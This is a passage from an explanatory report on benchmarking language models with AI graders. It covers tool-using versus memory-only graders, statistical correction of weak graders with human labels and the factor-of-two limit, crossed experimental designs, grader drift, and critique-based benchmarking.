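where TP is the number of successful attempts that the grader passed, FP the number of failed attempts that it passed, and FN the number of successful attempts that it rejected. Graders with tools averaged 0.72, a gain of 0.13 over graders without them, which implies an average of about 0.59 without tools.

F1 ignores the failed attempts that a grader correctly rejects, so a grader that passes everything can score close to 0.72. If half of the attempts had succeeded, it would score 2 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.67. The gain of 0.13 still shows that inspection helped, but the graders with tools were far from reliable.

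Shi and colleagues tested 13 models as graders without tools but, to save money, gave tools to only two of them, GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models might have gained more from tools, or less. The labels also vary in quality. People checked the results for the files, databases and office programs, but for 27 of the search attempts the label is a majority vote of six language models. The researchers also excluded search tasks whose answers change quickly, such as prices and travel, because they couldn't have repeated the test under the same conditions. A grader's own memory is least useful on these tasks.

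### PeerRank: search for the tested models but not for the graders

*PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite arrangement. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 35 questions, 420 in all. Every model answered every question and then marked all the answers from 1 to 10. A model's final score is the average mark it received from the other 11 when the names were hidden and the answers were in random order.

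Only the questions about current events came with search results, although the paper describes the answers as web-grounded. A search service supplied extracts from web pages for those questions, and every model received them in the same way. The models answered questions on general facts, reasoning, creative writing and practical advice without search. The graders couldn't search or see the extracts. Margalit and colleagues wanted them to mark only the submitted answer, so that a grader's own searches couldn't affect the result.

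Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, which makes AI software for businesses, and the other two work at Ben-Gurion University. Caura.ai had no model of its own to favour among the 12 models, but it does have an interest in the method looking good. It has published the code and data so that others can check the results.

The researchers checked the marks against known answers by running the same procedure on 264 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The correlation between a model's average mark from the other models and its real accuracy was 0.904, compared with 0.538 when each model marked only its own answers. On 611 GSM8K maths problems, the correlation for marks from other models was 0.873.

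These figures don't validate the marking of web-based answers. TruthfulQA dates from 2021, and a grader can check most of its questions from memory. It can check GSM8K problems by working them out. Neither test contains the kind of question for which PeerRank supplied search results, so neither measures how well a grader without search recognises a correct statement about last week's news. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare the marks on current-events questions with answers that people had checked.

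The correlations also cover only 12 models, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.69 to 0.97 for marks from other models and −0.05 to 0.85 for marks from the model itself.

Margalit and colleagues conclude that models are much better at judging others than themselves. Self-preference may be part of the reason, but differences in strictness could produce the same result. Suppose a strong model deserves a 9 and marks everyone a point too low, while a weaker model deserves an 8 and marks everyone a point too high. The strong model gives itself an 8 and the weaker model gives itself a 9, so their self-assigned scores rank them in the wrong order even though neither favours itself. Averaging the marks from 11 graders removes most of this effect. In PeerRank, the better models did mark more harshly, with a correlation of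 −0.755 between a model's own score and the average mark it gave to others.

The current-events questions had the lowest marks and the most disagreement among graders. The researchers suggest that search results conflicted or that models made things up. The graders could also have disagreed because only some had learned about an event in training. A low mark could mean that the answer was bad, or that it was good but the grader couldn't check it.

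### Outdated memory and false pages

A grader without search can misjudge recent facts in two ways. It may reject a correct fact because its training data contains an older one. For example, if a company changed its chief executive after the grader's training ended, the grader may mark the new name as an error. It may also accept any plausible claim, including an invented date, if its training data didn't cover the subject.

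PeerRank's marking instructions could make graders more likely to mark down correct answers that contain facts the graders don't know. The instructions tell graders to penalise confident details without support, such as made-up names and dates, and to treat citations as neutral. A grader can mistake a correct name it doesn't know for a made-up one, and the answer gets no credit for a citation that could have confirmed the name.

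Search removes many of these errors but adds others. Findeis and colleagues say that their fact-checker relies on the language model's judgement of the search results and doesn't verify the pages themselves. If the top result is outdated or false, the grader may reject a true statement or accept a false one. Walters and colleagues found that some tested models answered from search snippets without opening the pages, and a grader could do the same. The risk is greater when the tested model and the grader use the same search engine, because both may read the same false page and the grader will then treat the tested model's error as confirmed.

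Such errors can change which model ranks first. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 20 are about facts that recently changed. Model A, which searches well, gives the current fact for 18 of them and the outdated one for two. Model B gives the current fact for four and the outdated one for 16. On the other 80 questions, A gets 72 right and B gets 76, so the true scores are 90 for A and 80 for B. All the graders in the table grade those 80 questions correctly.

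| How the grader checks the 20 changed facts | Model A | Model B | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from before the changes | 74 | 92 | 80% |
| Search that always finds a current page | 90 | 80 | 100% |
| Search that finds an outdated page for five of them | 85 | 85 | 95% |

A grader with outdated knowledge passes outdated answers and fails current ones, so B scores much higher than A. In the last row, A gave the current fact and B the outdated one on all five affected questions. The grader judges 95% of each model's answers correctly, but its errors erase A's 10-point lead. By contrast, a tool that removes errors equally common for both models raises agreement but doesn't change their order.

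The studies of graders with tools measured how well the graders agreed with known answers, not how they ranked tested models. In the fact-checking test of Findeis and colleagues, the same model wrote both answers in every pair, so there were no models to rank. The TIR-Judge team also used its grader to pick the best of several answers to the same question. On competition mathematics and difficult programming tasks, its picks were right 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more often than those of RRM, a grader that reasons only in text. This shows a practical benefit of better grading, but it doesn't compare tested models.

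AJ-Bench takes its attempts from several models, so it could be used to test whether tools change how graders rank models, but its main measure is the F1 score rather than a ranking. PeerRank's ranking of models roughly matched their accuracy on two tests, but its graders never had search. To find out whether tools change a ranking, researchers would have to grade the same models' answers with and without tools, then compare both rankings with one based on answers that people had checked.

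## Correcting a weak grader with human labels

People can check a sample of a benchmark's answers when checking all of them would cost too much. If a model has graded the same sample, the difference between its marks and the human marks shows how far off the grader's average mark is, and the tester can correct the score by that amount. This works with a grader of any quality, but a weak grader saves little human work, particularly when the tested model is better than the grader.

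### How the correction works

Let Y be the human label on an answer and G the grader's mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. People and the grader both mark n answers, and the grader alone marks another N. The corrected score is

(average of G over the N answers) + (average of Y − G over the n answers).

For example, suppose a tested model is right 90% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The grader then gives the model a score of 86.5%. People label 400 of the model's answers. In a typical sample, they mark 360 as right and 40 as wrong, while the grader accepts 342 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, or 86.5% of the sample. The grader's score on the sample is 3.5 points below the human score of 90%, so adding 3.5 points to its overall score of 86.5% gives the true 90%.

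The estimate varies from sample to sample but is right on average. Let a be the true accuracy and S the share of answers that the grader passes. The first average has an expected value of S. If people label a random sample, the second has an expected value of a − S, so their sum is a, however accurate the grader is. This result depends on the sample being random. If people label only short answers, on which the grader makes few mistakes, the correction will be too small for the rest.

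### How many labels the grader saves

The correction removes the bias but not the random error from having only n human labels. It can even add random error, because Y − G varies a lot when the grader is poor. Statisticians therefore give the grader's marks a weight λ:

(average of Y over n) + λ × (average of G over N − average of G over n).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the simple correction, and with λ = 0, the grader is not used. The bracketed term has an expected value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

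If the grader can mark an unlimited number of answers, its average over N has no random error, and the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, G) + λ² Var(G)).

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, G)/Var(G). Putting that value back in gives

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between human labels and model marks. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so each label now does the work of 1/(1 − r²) labels. With a limited N, r² shrinks by the factor N/(N + n).

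For pass or fail marks, with t and f the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts,

r² = a(1 − a)(t − f)² / (S(1 − S)).

In the example above, r² is 0.557, so the 400 human labels combined with the grader give an estimate about as precise as 900 human labels alone would. That grader agrees with people on 94.5% of answers, which is higher than the tested model's 90% accuracy. Weaker graders reduce the number of human labels needed by much less.

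### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a grader that performs worse than the tested model can at most double the value of each human label. They assume that:

- Human labels and model marks are both pass or fail.
- People label a uniformly random sample.
- The method is unbiased whatever the grader's error rates are, and it doesn't model how those rates vary from question to question.
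- The grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The last assumption is in the definition of a worse grader, which compares success at grading with success at answering. This comparison makes most sense when grading and answering are about equally hard. A grader with a correct reference answer may agree with people 98% of the time on questions it couldn't answer itself, and then the limit doesn't apply.

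The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method beats the weighted correction. The gain therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − r²). They then search for the largest r² that the last assumption allows. If the grader accepts every wrong answer, r² is at most 1/9. The highest values occur when it rejects every wrong answer and its agreement with people equals the tested model's accuracy a. In that case

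r² = 1 − 1/(2a),

which approaches 1/2 as a approaches 1.

The limit is so low because even the best grader that the assumption allows rejects many right answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, this grader rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. r² is then 0.44, and 1,000 human labels combined with the grader give as precise an estimate as 1,800 human labels alone. The limit rises gradually for better graders. If a grader makes at least half as many mistakes as the tested model, the gain is at most fourfold.

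A grader can also give a probability instead of a pass or fail mark. Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, which covers only the weighted correction and not every unbiased method. They first recalibrate the marks, so that a share p of the answers marked p are right. The squared error on such answers averages p(1 − p). The probability that the grader assigns to the true label, which they call soft agreement, averages p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Over all answers, if A is the average soft agreement, the average squared error is therefore (1 − A)/2, and

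r² = 1 − (1 − A)/(2a(1 − a)).

If A is no greater than a, then r² is at most 1 − 1/(2a), which is again below 1/2. Recalibration never lowers the correlation, so the limit also holds for the original marks.

### An example with two-choice questions

Suppose every question has two options, the tested model is right 90% of the time and the grader 80%, and their errors are independent. The grader accepts any answer that matches its own.

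| Tested model | Grader's own answer | Share of questions | Human label | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 18% | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, both models chose the only wrong option, so the grader accepts the answer. Altogether it passes 74% of the answers, 16 points too few. The covariance of the two marks is 0.72 − 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.054, and their variances are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. This gives

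r² = 0.054² / (0.09 × 0.1924) = 0.168.

With the best weight on the grader, which is only 0.28, 1,000 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,200 labels would give without the grader, since 1/(1 − 0.168) = 1.20. The simple correction gives the grader full weight. The same 1,000 labels would then be equivalent to only about 520 without the grader, so the tester would do better to ignore it.

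Models often make the same mistakes, which makes the grader less useful. The next table keeps both models' accuracies fixed and varies how often they are wrong together.

| Questions that both get wrong | Uncorrected score | r² | Work done by 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.26 | 1,350 |
| 2% (independent errors) | 74% | 0.17 | 1,200 |
| 10% (all of the tested model's errors) | 90% | 0.01 | 1,010 |

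The grader agrees with people on 80% of answers in every row, so the agreement rate is a poor predictor of how much work the grader saves. In the last row, the uncorrected score is exactly right because the grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. But the tester can't know that without human labels, and the grader barely reduces the number needed.

The same grader would also rank a better model below a weaker one. Suppose the better model gets 95% of the questions right, including every question the grader gets right. The grader passes the 80% that both get right and the 5% that both get wrong, so the better model scores 85%, while the weaker one scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions when each tested model gets right every question that the grader gets right.

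### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The graders, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, marked an answer correct if it matched their own, and the answer key served as the human labels. The gain stayed below two for every tested model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the graders. This included some cases where the grader was stronger than the tested model.

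In a test on MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers from six models, and the majority vote of human experts counted as the truth. The gain again stayed below two, though it came close for some models. On MMLU, using probabilities instead of pass or fail marks helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the grader, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are old, and the MMLU test covers only graders that rely on their own answers, not those with a reference answer or a search engine.

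*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making the correction. The researchers used data from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, to compare Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders. A random 10% of the pairs kept their human labels. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 random splits and measured the average width of the 90% confidence intervals.

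| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Weighted correction | 0.27–0.30 |
| Simple correction | 0.35–0.44 |
| Estimating t and f, then solving for a | 0.76–0.96 |

The last method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, rearranges the formula for the observed score:

a = (S − f)/(t − f).

Dividing by t − f magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In this test, the estimates of t − f were between 0.14 and 0.46, and an interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate.

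Chen and colleagues recommend the weighted correction, which is clearly the best of the three, but they don't compare it with using the human labels alone. With those alone, the standard formula gives an interval at most about 0.26 wide for 41 labels and 0.24 for 49, so there is no sign that using the graders reduced the number of human labels needed here. The formula for r² predicts this result for such weak graders.

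### Choosing which answers people label

The factor-of-two limit applies to uniformly random samples. A tester can instead sort the answers into those the grader accepted and those it rejected, draw a random sample from each group, and weight each group by its size. The estimate is still unbiased, and people can spend more time on the group where the grader makes more mistakes.

In the two-choice example with independent errors, about 97% of the 74% of answers the grader accepts are correct, as are about 69% of the 26% it rejects. If people label 500 answers from each group, the 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,560 labels would without the grader, compared with 1,200 if the 1,000 answers are chosen at random. With the grader that rejected 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the same split would make 1,000 labels equivalent to 4,500, well above the limit.

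Sorting by subject seems to help less. Dorner and colleagues calculated the gain separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, the gain never reached two in any subject. The gain exceeded two in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama did.

### Reusing labels from other models

All of these methods need human labels on each new model's answers. To reduce the labeling, one could label the answers of only a few models, estimate the grader's error rates once, and use those rates to correct the scores of later models. This works only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model.

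Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison between them much worse. On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but Mistral Large's uncorrected marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. The weighted correction, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right order but about three times the true gap.

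Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had more success with shared error rates. The team, mostly from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then graded all the feedback, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of them. About 92% of the labelled feedback was valid, so even a grader that accepted everything would have looked accurate. Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

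The researchers tried to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid. The table shows the largest error among the six labelled models, except in the last row.

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Least accurate single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of all 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Rejection if any 4 of the 14 object, after repairs | 2.8 |
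| Regression with labels from five models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were absent or in the wrong format. Rejecting feedback when at least four graders objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. But more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could catch it. The researchers also needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four.

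The regression applies the observed-score formula to every pair of models. With 14 models in both roles, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns, which are each model's share of valid feedback and each grader's t and f. The unknowns are estimated by fitting them to the pass rates and to the human labels where these exist.

Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. More model grading can't solve this, because different explanations fit the same data. If a grader passes 94% of a model's feedback, the feedback may be 94% valid and the grader perfect, or 90% valid and the grader lenient. Human labels on one model's feedback set the scale well enough to match the best voting rule, and labels on feedback from two or more models did better.

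The 1.2 is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures because it is the average of six tests rather than the worst of them, and each test covered only one model, with the other five used for calibration. The regression's advantage still seems real, because with four or more labelled models, even the least favourable choice of them gave a lower error than the best voting rule, whose error was 4.4 points without the repairs.

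The regression also used many labels, though they came from few models. The labels from five models cover about 5,000 pieces of feedback, and AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the university centre behind the study, puts the work at about 200 hours. Labelling about 400 pieces from a new model would give similar accuracy without any grader, so the regression saves work only if the team tests more than about a dozen new models.

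This result is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which applies to methods that stay unbiased without assuming that each grader's error rates carry over from other models to the new one. The regression makes that assumption, so it needs no labels on the new model. With a grader that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback, labels on the new model's own output would still gain only about 6% from the weighted correction.

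Even a small change in the grader's acceptance rates can cause a large error in the corrected score. Suppose that the grader accepts 98% of a new model's valid feedback instead of 96%, perhaps because the model writes more clearly. If 92.4% of the model's feedback is valid, the grader passes 96.3% of all its feedback, and the formula with the old rates estimates that 101% is valid. Using 14 graders reduces this error only if they don't all react to the new model in the same way.

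Jain and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may vary with the model and problem difficulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an extension that lets these rates differ between groups of answers. That could help with difficulty, but a new model's style could still change the rates within a group. Before reusing labels, a tester should have people label a small sample of the new model's answers to check whether the old rates still hold.

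### When the human labels are wrong

The correction moves a score towards the average human label, whether or not the human labels are right. If people accept 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a corrected score of 91.2%, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 84.4%. The 10-point gap between the models shrinks to 6.8 points. Collecting more labels narrows the confidence intervals around these scores but doesn't remove the errors.

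The effect is worse if people make different mistakes when labelling different models' answers, for example because one model writes more convincingly. If the grader accepts the same convincing but wrong answers as the people do, its marks correlate more strongly with their labels. The calculation then gives a larger saving and a narrower interval, although neither the labels nor the marks are more accurate. In the regression, wrong labels distort every grader's estimated error rates, which in turn distort the score of every later model.

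Random errors do less harm to a ranking. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, while Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time, put several of the ten leading models in the wrong order. Labels with occasional random errors may therefore be good enough to rank models, though not to measure their accuracy.

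Expert labels cost more than crowd labels, so a tester can have crowd workers do part of the grading and correct their labels with a random sample of expert labels. The factor-of-two limit applies here too. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the tested model, even unlimited crowd labels can at most double the value of each expert label.

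## Benchmark designs that control for the evaluator

Two benchmarks usually differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the question writer or the grader. A crossed experiment solves this by testing every combination of the settings that might matter and keeping everything else the same.

### Eight combinations of tools

The question writer, the tested model and the grader can each work with or without tools, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. These conditions can share questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't need eight full runs. The writer produces one set of questions with tools and one without, the tested model answers each set both ways, and the grader marks each of the four sets of answers both ways. Each role should keep the same model and, as far as possible, the same prompt throughout. Otherwise, the effect of a better prompt could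 be mistaken for a benefit of the tools.

In this invented example, the tool is web search and the scores are those of a single tested model.

| Question writer | Grader | Tested model without search | Tested model with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No search | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| No search | Search | 78% | 86% | 8 |
| Search | No search | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Search | Search | 46% | 78% | 32 |

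The main effect of the tested model's search is the average gain it produces over all four rows, (4 + 8 + 12 + 32)/4 = 14 points. An interaction means the effect of one role's tools depends on another role's tools. Here the tested model gains an average of 6 points from search when the writer had no search and 22 when it did, an interaction of 16 points. The writer without search may have asked mostly about things the tested model already knew.

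Giving the grader search lowers the tested model's closed-book scores by 3 points on average and raises its scores with search by 9, so the main effect of only 3 points understates the importance of the grader's search. A grader without search might be relying on outdated knowledge. If so, it would hide 20 of the 32 points that the tested model gains from search on the questions written with search. People would have to check a random sample from each set of answers to test this explanation, because the scores alone don't show which grader is more accurate.

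Most benchmark builders need only some of the eight conditions.

| What the builder wants to know | Conditions to run |
|---|---|
| How much tools help the tested model | Two: the tested model with and without tools, on the same questions and with the same grader |
| Whether the grader's tools change that result | Four: both sets of answers to one set of questions, marked by both graders |
| Whether the writer's tools make the questions harder | Two: both sets of questions, answered closed-book and marked by the same grader |
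| Whether the tested model needs tools because the writer had them | Four: both sets of questions, answered with and without tools and marked by the same grader |

For the last two, people also have to check the questions and reference answers, because faulty questions lower scores just as hard ones do.

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate all three main effects from four conditions: the one in which every role has tools and the three in which only one role has them. In the example, this gives (78 + 78)/2 − (84 + 50)/2 = 11 points as the effect of the grader's search, whereas the full table gives 3. The estimates differ because the four conditions cannot separate the grader's effect from the interaction between the writer and the tested model. The method is reliable only if the interactions are small, which is unlikely with tools.

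### Crossing model families

The same design can test whether graders favour models from their own family. Suppose companies A and B each supply a tested model and a grader, and both graders mark both models' answers. A's model leads by 5 points under A's grader and trails by 1 point under B's. The difference, 5 − (−1) = 6 points, is the two graders' combined preference for their own families. The subtraction removes any real difference between the models and any strictness that affects both models equally.

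These figures don't show how much of the 6 points comes from each grader. A's grader might be responsible for all of it, or each might favour its own family by 3 points. A grader from a third company can help, but it may have its own preferences. Human labels on a sample can show how much each grader contributes, though using a grader weaker than the tested models can at most halve the number of labels needed.

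If three model families each serve as question writer, test taker and grader, there are 27 combinations. Testing all of them lets the benchmark builder separate a model's advantage on its own family's questions from its advantage with its own family's grader. In their translation experiment, Xu and colleagues could separate the two only by adding human-written texts and a different scoring system. If 27 combinations cost too much to run, the builder can choose a writer and grader from a family that has no model in the test, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

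### Tests that changed the grader

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu et al., 2026) changed the grader in tests where the tested model can ask it questions. The mathematics test uses 52 hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, and the grader has a worked solution to each. The tested model has 20 turns, and on each it can either ask about one step or submit an answer. The grader replies to questions with yes, no, both or irrelevant, and marks answers correct or incorrect. In a problem about reducing a list of numbers to zeros, one model asked whether this was possible only for lists that contained 0 or a pair of opposite numbers. The grader replied yes, and the model then worked out the answer.

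The table shows the range of scores that three tested models got from different graders, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Tested model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 34.6% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 32.7% | 38.5% |

Gemini's lowest score was 11.5 points above the highest score of either DeepSeek or Kimi, so it came first with every grader. The order of the other two is less certain because their ranges overlap. DeepSeek solved 18 problems with one grader and 25 with another. Some of that difference may come from the help it received, since a grader's wrong answer to a question can mislead the model.

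In another test, models write code for a web page from a short description, and the grader compares the result with a picture of the intended page. Yue and colleagues used three graders, two of which are included here.

| Tested model | Score from Qwen-VL-Max | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 58.06 | 42.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.22 | 31.28 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 |
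| Qwen3-Max | 52.64 | 30.40 |

Both graders put the models in the same order, but GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok grew from 0.84 to 10.92 points. A change of the same size in Grok's favour would have put Grok about 9 points ahead, so the unchanged order doesn't mean that the graders treated the models alike. The researchers also changed the model that writes the description whenever they changed the grader, so some of the difference may come from the descriptions.

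*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested the effect of changing the grader in a different task. The grader reads models' correct answers to easy questions, and the researchers use its judgments to predict how well those models will do on hard questions. In pairwise grading, the grader picks the answer that seems to come from the more capable model. In absolute grading, it rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10.

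In one example, two models correctly answered a question in quantum mechanics. The grader rated both answers 6, so absolute grading couldn't separate them. In pairwise grading, it chose the stronger model's answer in either order because that answer proved the result, but it missed a false statement in the proof.

Across 16 models, the average squared error of the predictions was 0.26 for pairwise grading and 1.01 for absolute grading. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of grader. Switching between pairwise and absolute grading changed the average error in a given subject and half-year by a median of 0.78, compared with 0.30 for changing the grader. But the grader also matters, because 0.30 is more than the average error of pairwise grading. The candidate graders were the three strongest models from the previous half-year, so the test didn't cover weak graders.

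These results are compatible with cases such as Omni-MATH-2, where a new grader changed which model came first. Two models swap places only if the new grader shifts their relative scores in favor of the trailing model by more than the original gap. On Omni-MATH-2, the shift was 6.6 points and the original gap was 3.6. In the interactive mathematics test, Gemini was too far ahead for a shift of that size to put another model first. Replacing a grader with a much stronger one, as happened with Omni-Judge, is also likely to produce larger shifts. A test of whether rankings stay the same under different graders should therefore include models with nearly equal scores and at least one grader much weaker than the rest.

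### Freezing or updating the grader

A benchmark that runs for years can keep the same grader to keep the marking consistent, but the tested models may change in ways the grader can't handle. The saturation study found this problem in mathematics when it used graders from late 2024 to assess models from early 2025. The newer models included the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The graders greatly underestimated the five reasoning models, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other models.

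Hiding the reasoning from the grader cut the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, but with so few models, the drop could be due to chance. The researchers had also calibrated their predictions on models from late 2024, so a newer grader alone might not have solved the problem.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied ageing in graders that had received extra training for the job. They divided nine models into four weaker, mostly older ones, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and five stronger, mostly newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They paired right and wrong answers from the same model, then trained some graders on the weaker models' answers and others on the stronger models' answers. Three base models and three training methods gave nine comparisons.

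| Comparison in mathematics | Change in the grader's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Grader trained on weaker models' answers, when it marks stronger models' answers instead | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Marking stronger models' answers, after training on such answers instead of weaker ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Marking weaker models' answers, after training on stronger models' answers instead | −3.3 to +2.1 |

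All nine graders trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate when they marked the stronger models' answers. Strong models' mistakes may be harder for any grader to spot, but retraining helped in every case, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training. Retraining did little harm to accuracy on the weaker models' answers, which fell for six of the nine graders and rose for three. Training on the weaker models' answers first and the stronger ones afterwards gave more balanced results. The graders in this study had 8 to 24 billion parameters and no reference answers, so a large general-purpose model with a reference answer may become outdated more slowly.

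Updating the grader makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If the benchmark's operators have kept older models' answers, they can regrade them with the new grader. For example, an older model might have scored 80% with the old grader, while a newer model scores 86% with the new one. If the new grader gives the older model's answers 84%, the newer model is only 2 points ahead, and the other 4 points of the original gap came from the change of grader.

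Evaluators can save work by regrading only a few old models and adjusting the other old scores by the average change. This works only if the new grader changes every model's score by about the same amount. On Omni-MATH-2, the change ranged from −0.1 to +6.5 points across five models, so an average adjustment would have been wrong for most of them.

Regrading has other limits. The new grader has to judge an answer about current events by the facts on the day the model wrote it. Regrading only the final answers isn't enough for an interactive test, because a different grader would have given the model different replies during the test. Regrading also doesn't show which grader is right, so people still need to check a sample.

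A grader can change even when the operators intend to keep it fixed. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update their hosted models without announcing it. Operators can detect such changes by having the grader mark the same stored answers at regular intervals, or avoid them by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy.

### Letting models look for errors

The designs described so far work best when someone has a reliable reference answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) proposes a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for questions too hard for people to answer or mark. An answer stands unless an opponent can point to a specific error and defend the claim. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its steps.

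The method has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. Every other model looks for errors in that answer and faults in the question. A single successful objection removes the question.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or objects to it. It can object that the answer is wrong, that it leaves out steps needed to check it, or that the question is faulty after all.
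5. The two models may debate the objection, with up to five turns each.
6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on the objection. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the rest.

The answering model wins if its answer stands, and the question writer wins if its objection succeeds or the other model gives no answer. Faulty questions and unresolved disputes don't count. The researchers turn the results into Elo-style ratings with the formula

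P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − d)),

where b is the answering model's strength and d is the difficulty of the question. When b and d are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of standing. When b is 1 higher, the chance is 73%. The difficulty has two parts, one for the model that wrote the question and one for the question itself. Both come from the results, so nobody has to judge in advance how hard a question is.

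Marro and colleagues tried the method with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions before the check in step 2. The ratings' rank correlation with scores on three human-written maths competitions was between 0.82 and 0.85, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get when models differ this much in ability. The ratings predicted 92% of results on questions held back from the calculation, compared with 65% for a simple prediction from the overall win rate.

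People spent about 90 hours deciding disputed cases. Replacing them with any one of the models barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This was true even of GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions. The result supports the idea that a weak grader can judge a specific claim about work it couldn't have produced, although GPT-3.5 didn't have to find the errors because another model had already pointed to them.

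The method's main weakness is that errors can go unnoticed. In step 2 every other model checks the question writer's answer, but in step 4 only the question writer checks the other models' answers. If GPT-3.5 wrote the question, GPT-3.5 has to find any mistake in GPT-5.2's answer. An answer may stand because the question was easy or because the question writer was a weak critic, and the results can't show which. Each model therefore gets a single rating that covers both writing questions and finding errors.

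To estimate the number of missed errors, Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions between unrefuted answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs of these answers (4.2%) incompatible, which normally means that at least one of the two is wrong. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included one of GPT-3.5's answers, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. But leading models may also make the same mistakes as each other, and this method can't detect wrong answers that agree.

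An answer that no critic has refuted is only as reliable as the strongest critic that has checked it. A better critic may later refute it, or find an error in the question writer's own answer and remove the question. Marro and colleagues suggest rerunning old questions with stronger critics. The method also needs a subject in which critics can point to specific errors, so it suits mathematics and code better than creative writing.

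### Agreement beyond chance

All of these designs eventually require a comparison between a grader and people. The usual measure is their raw agreement, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

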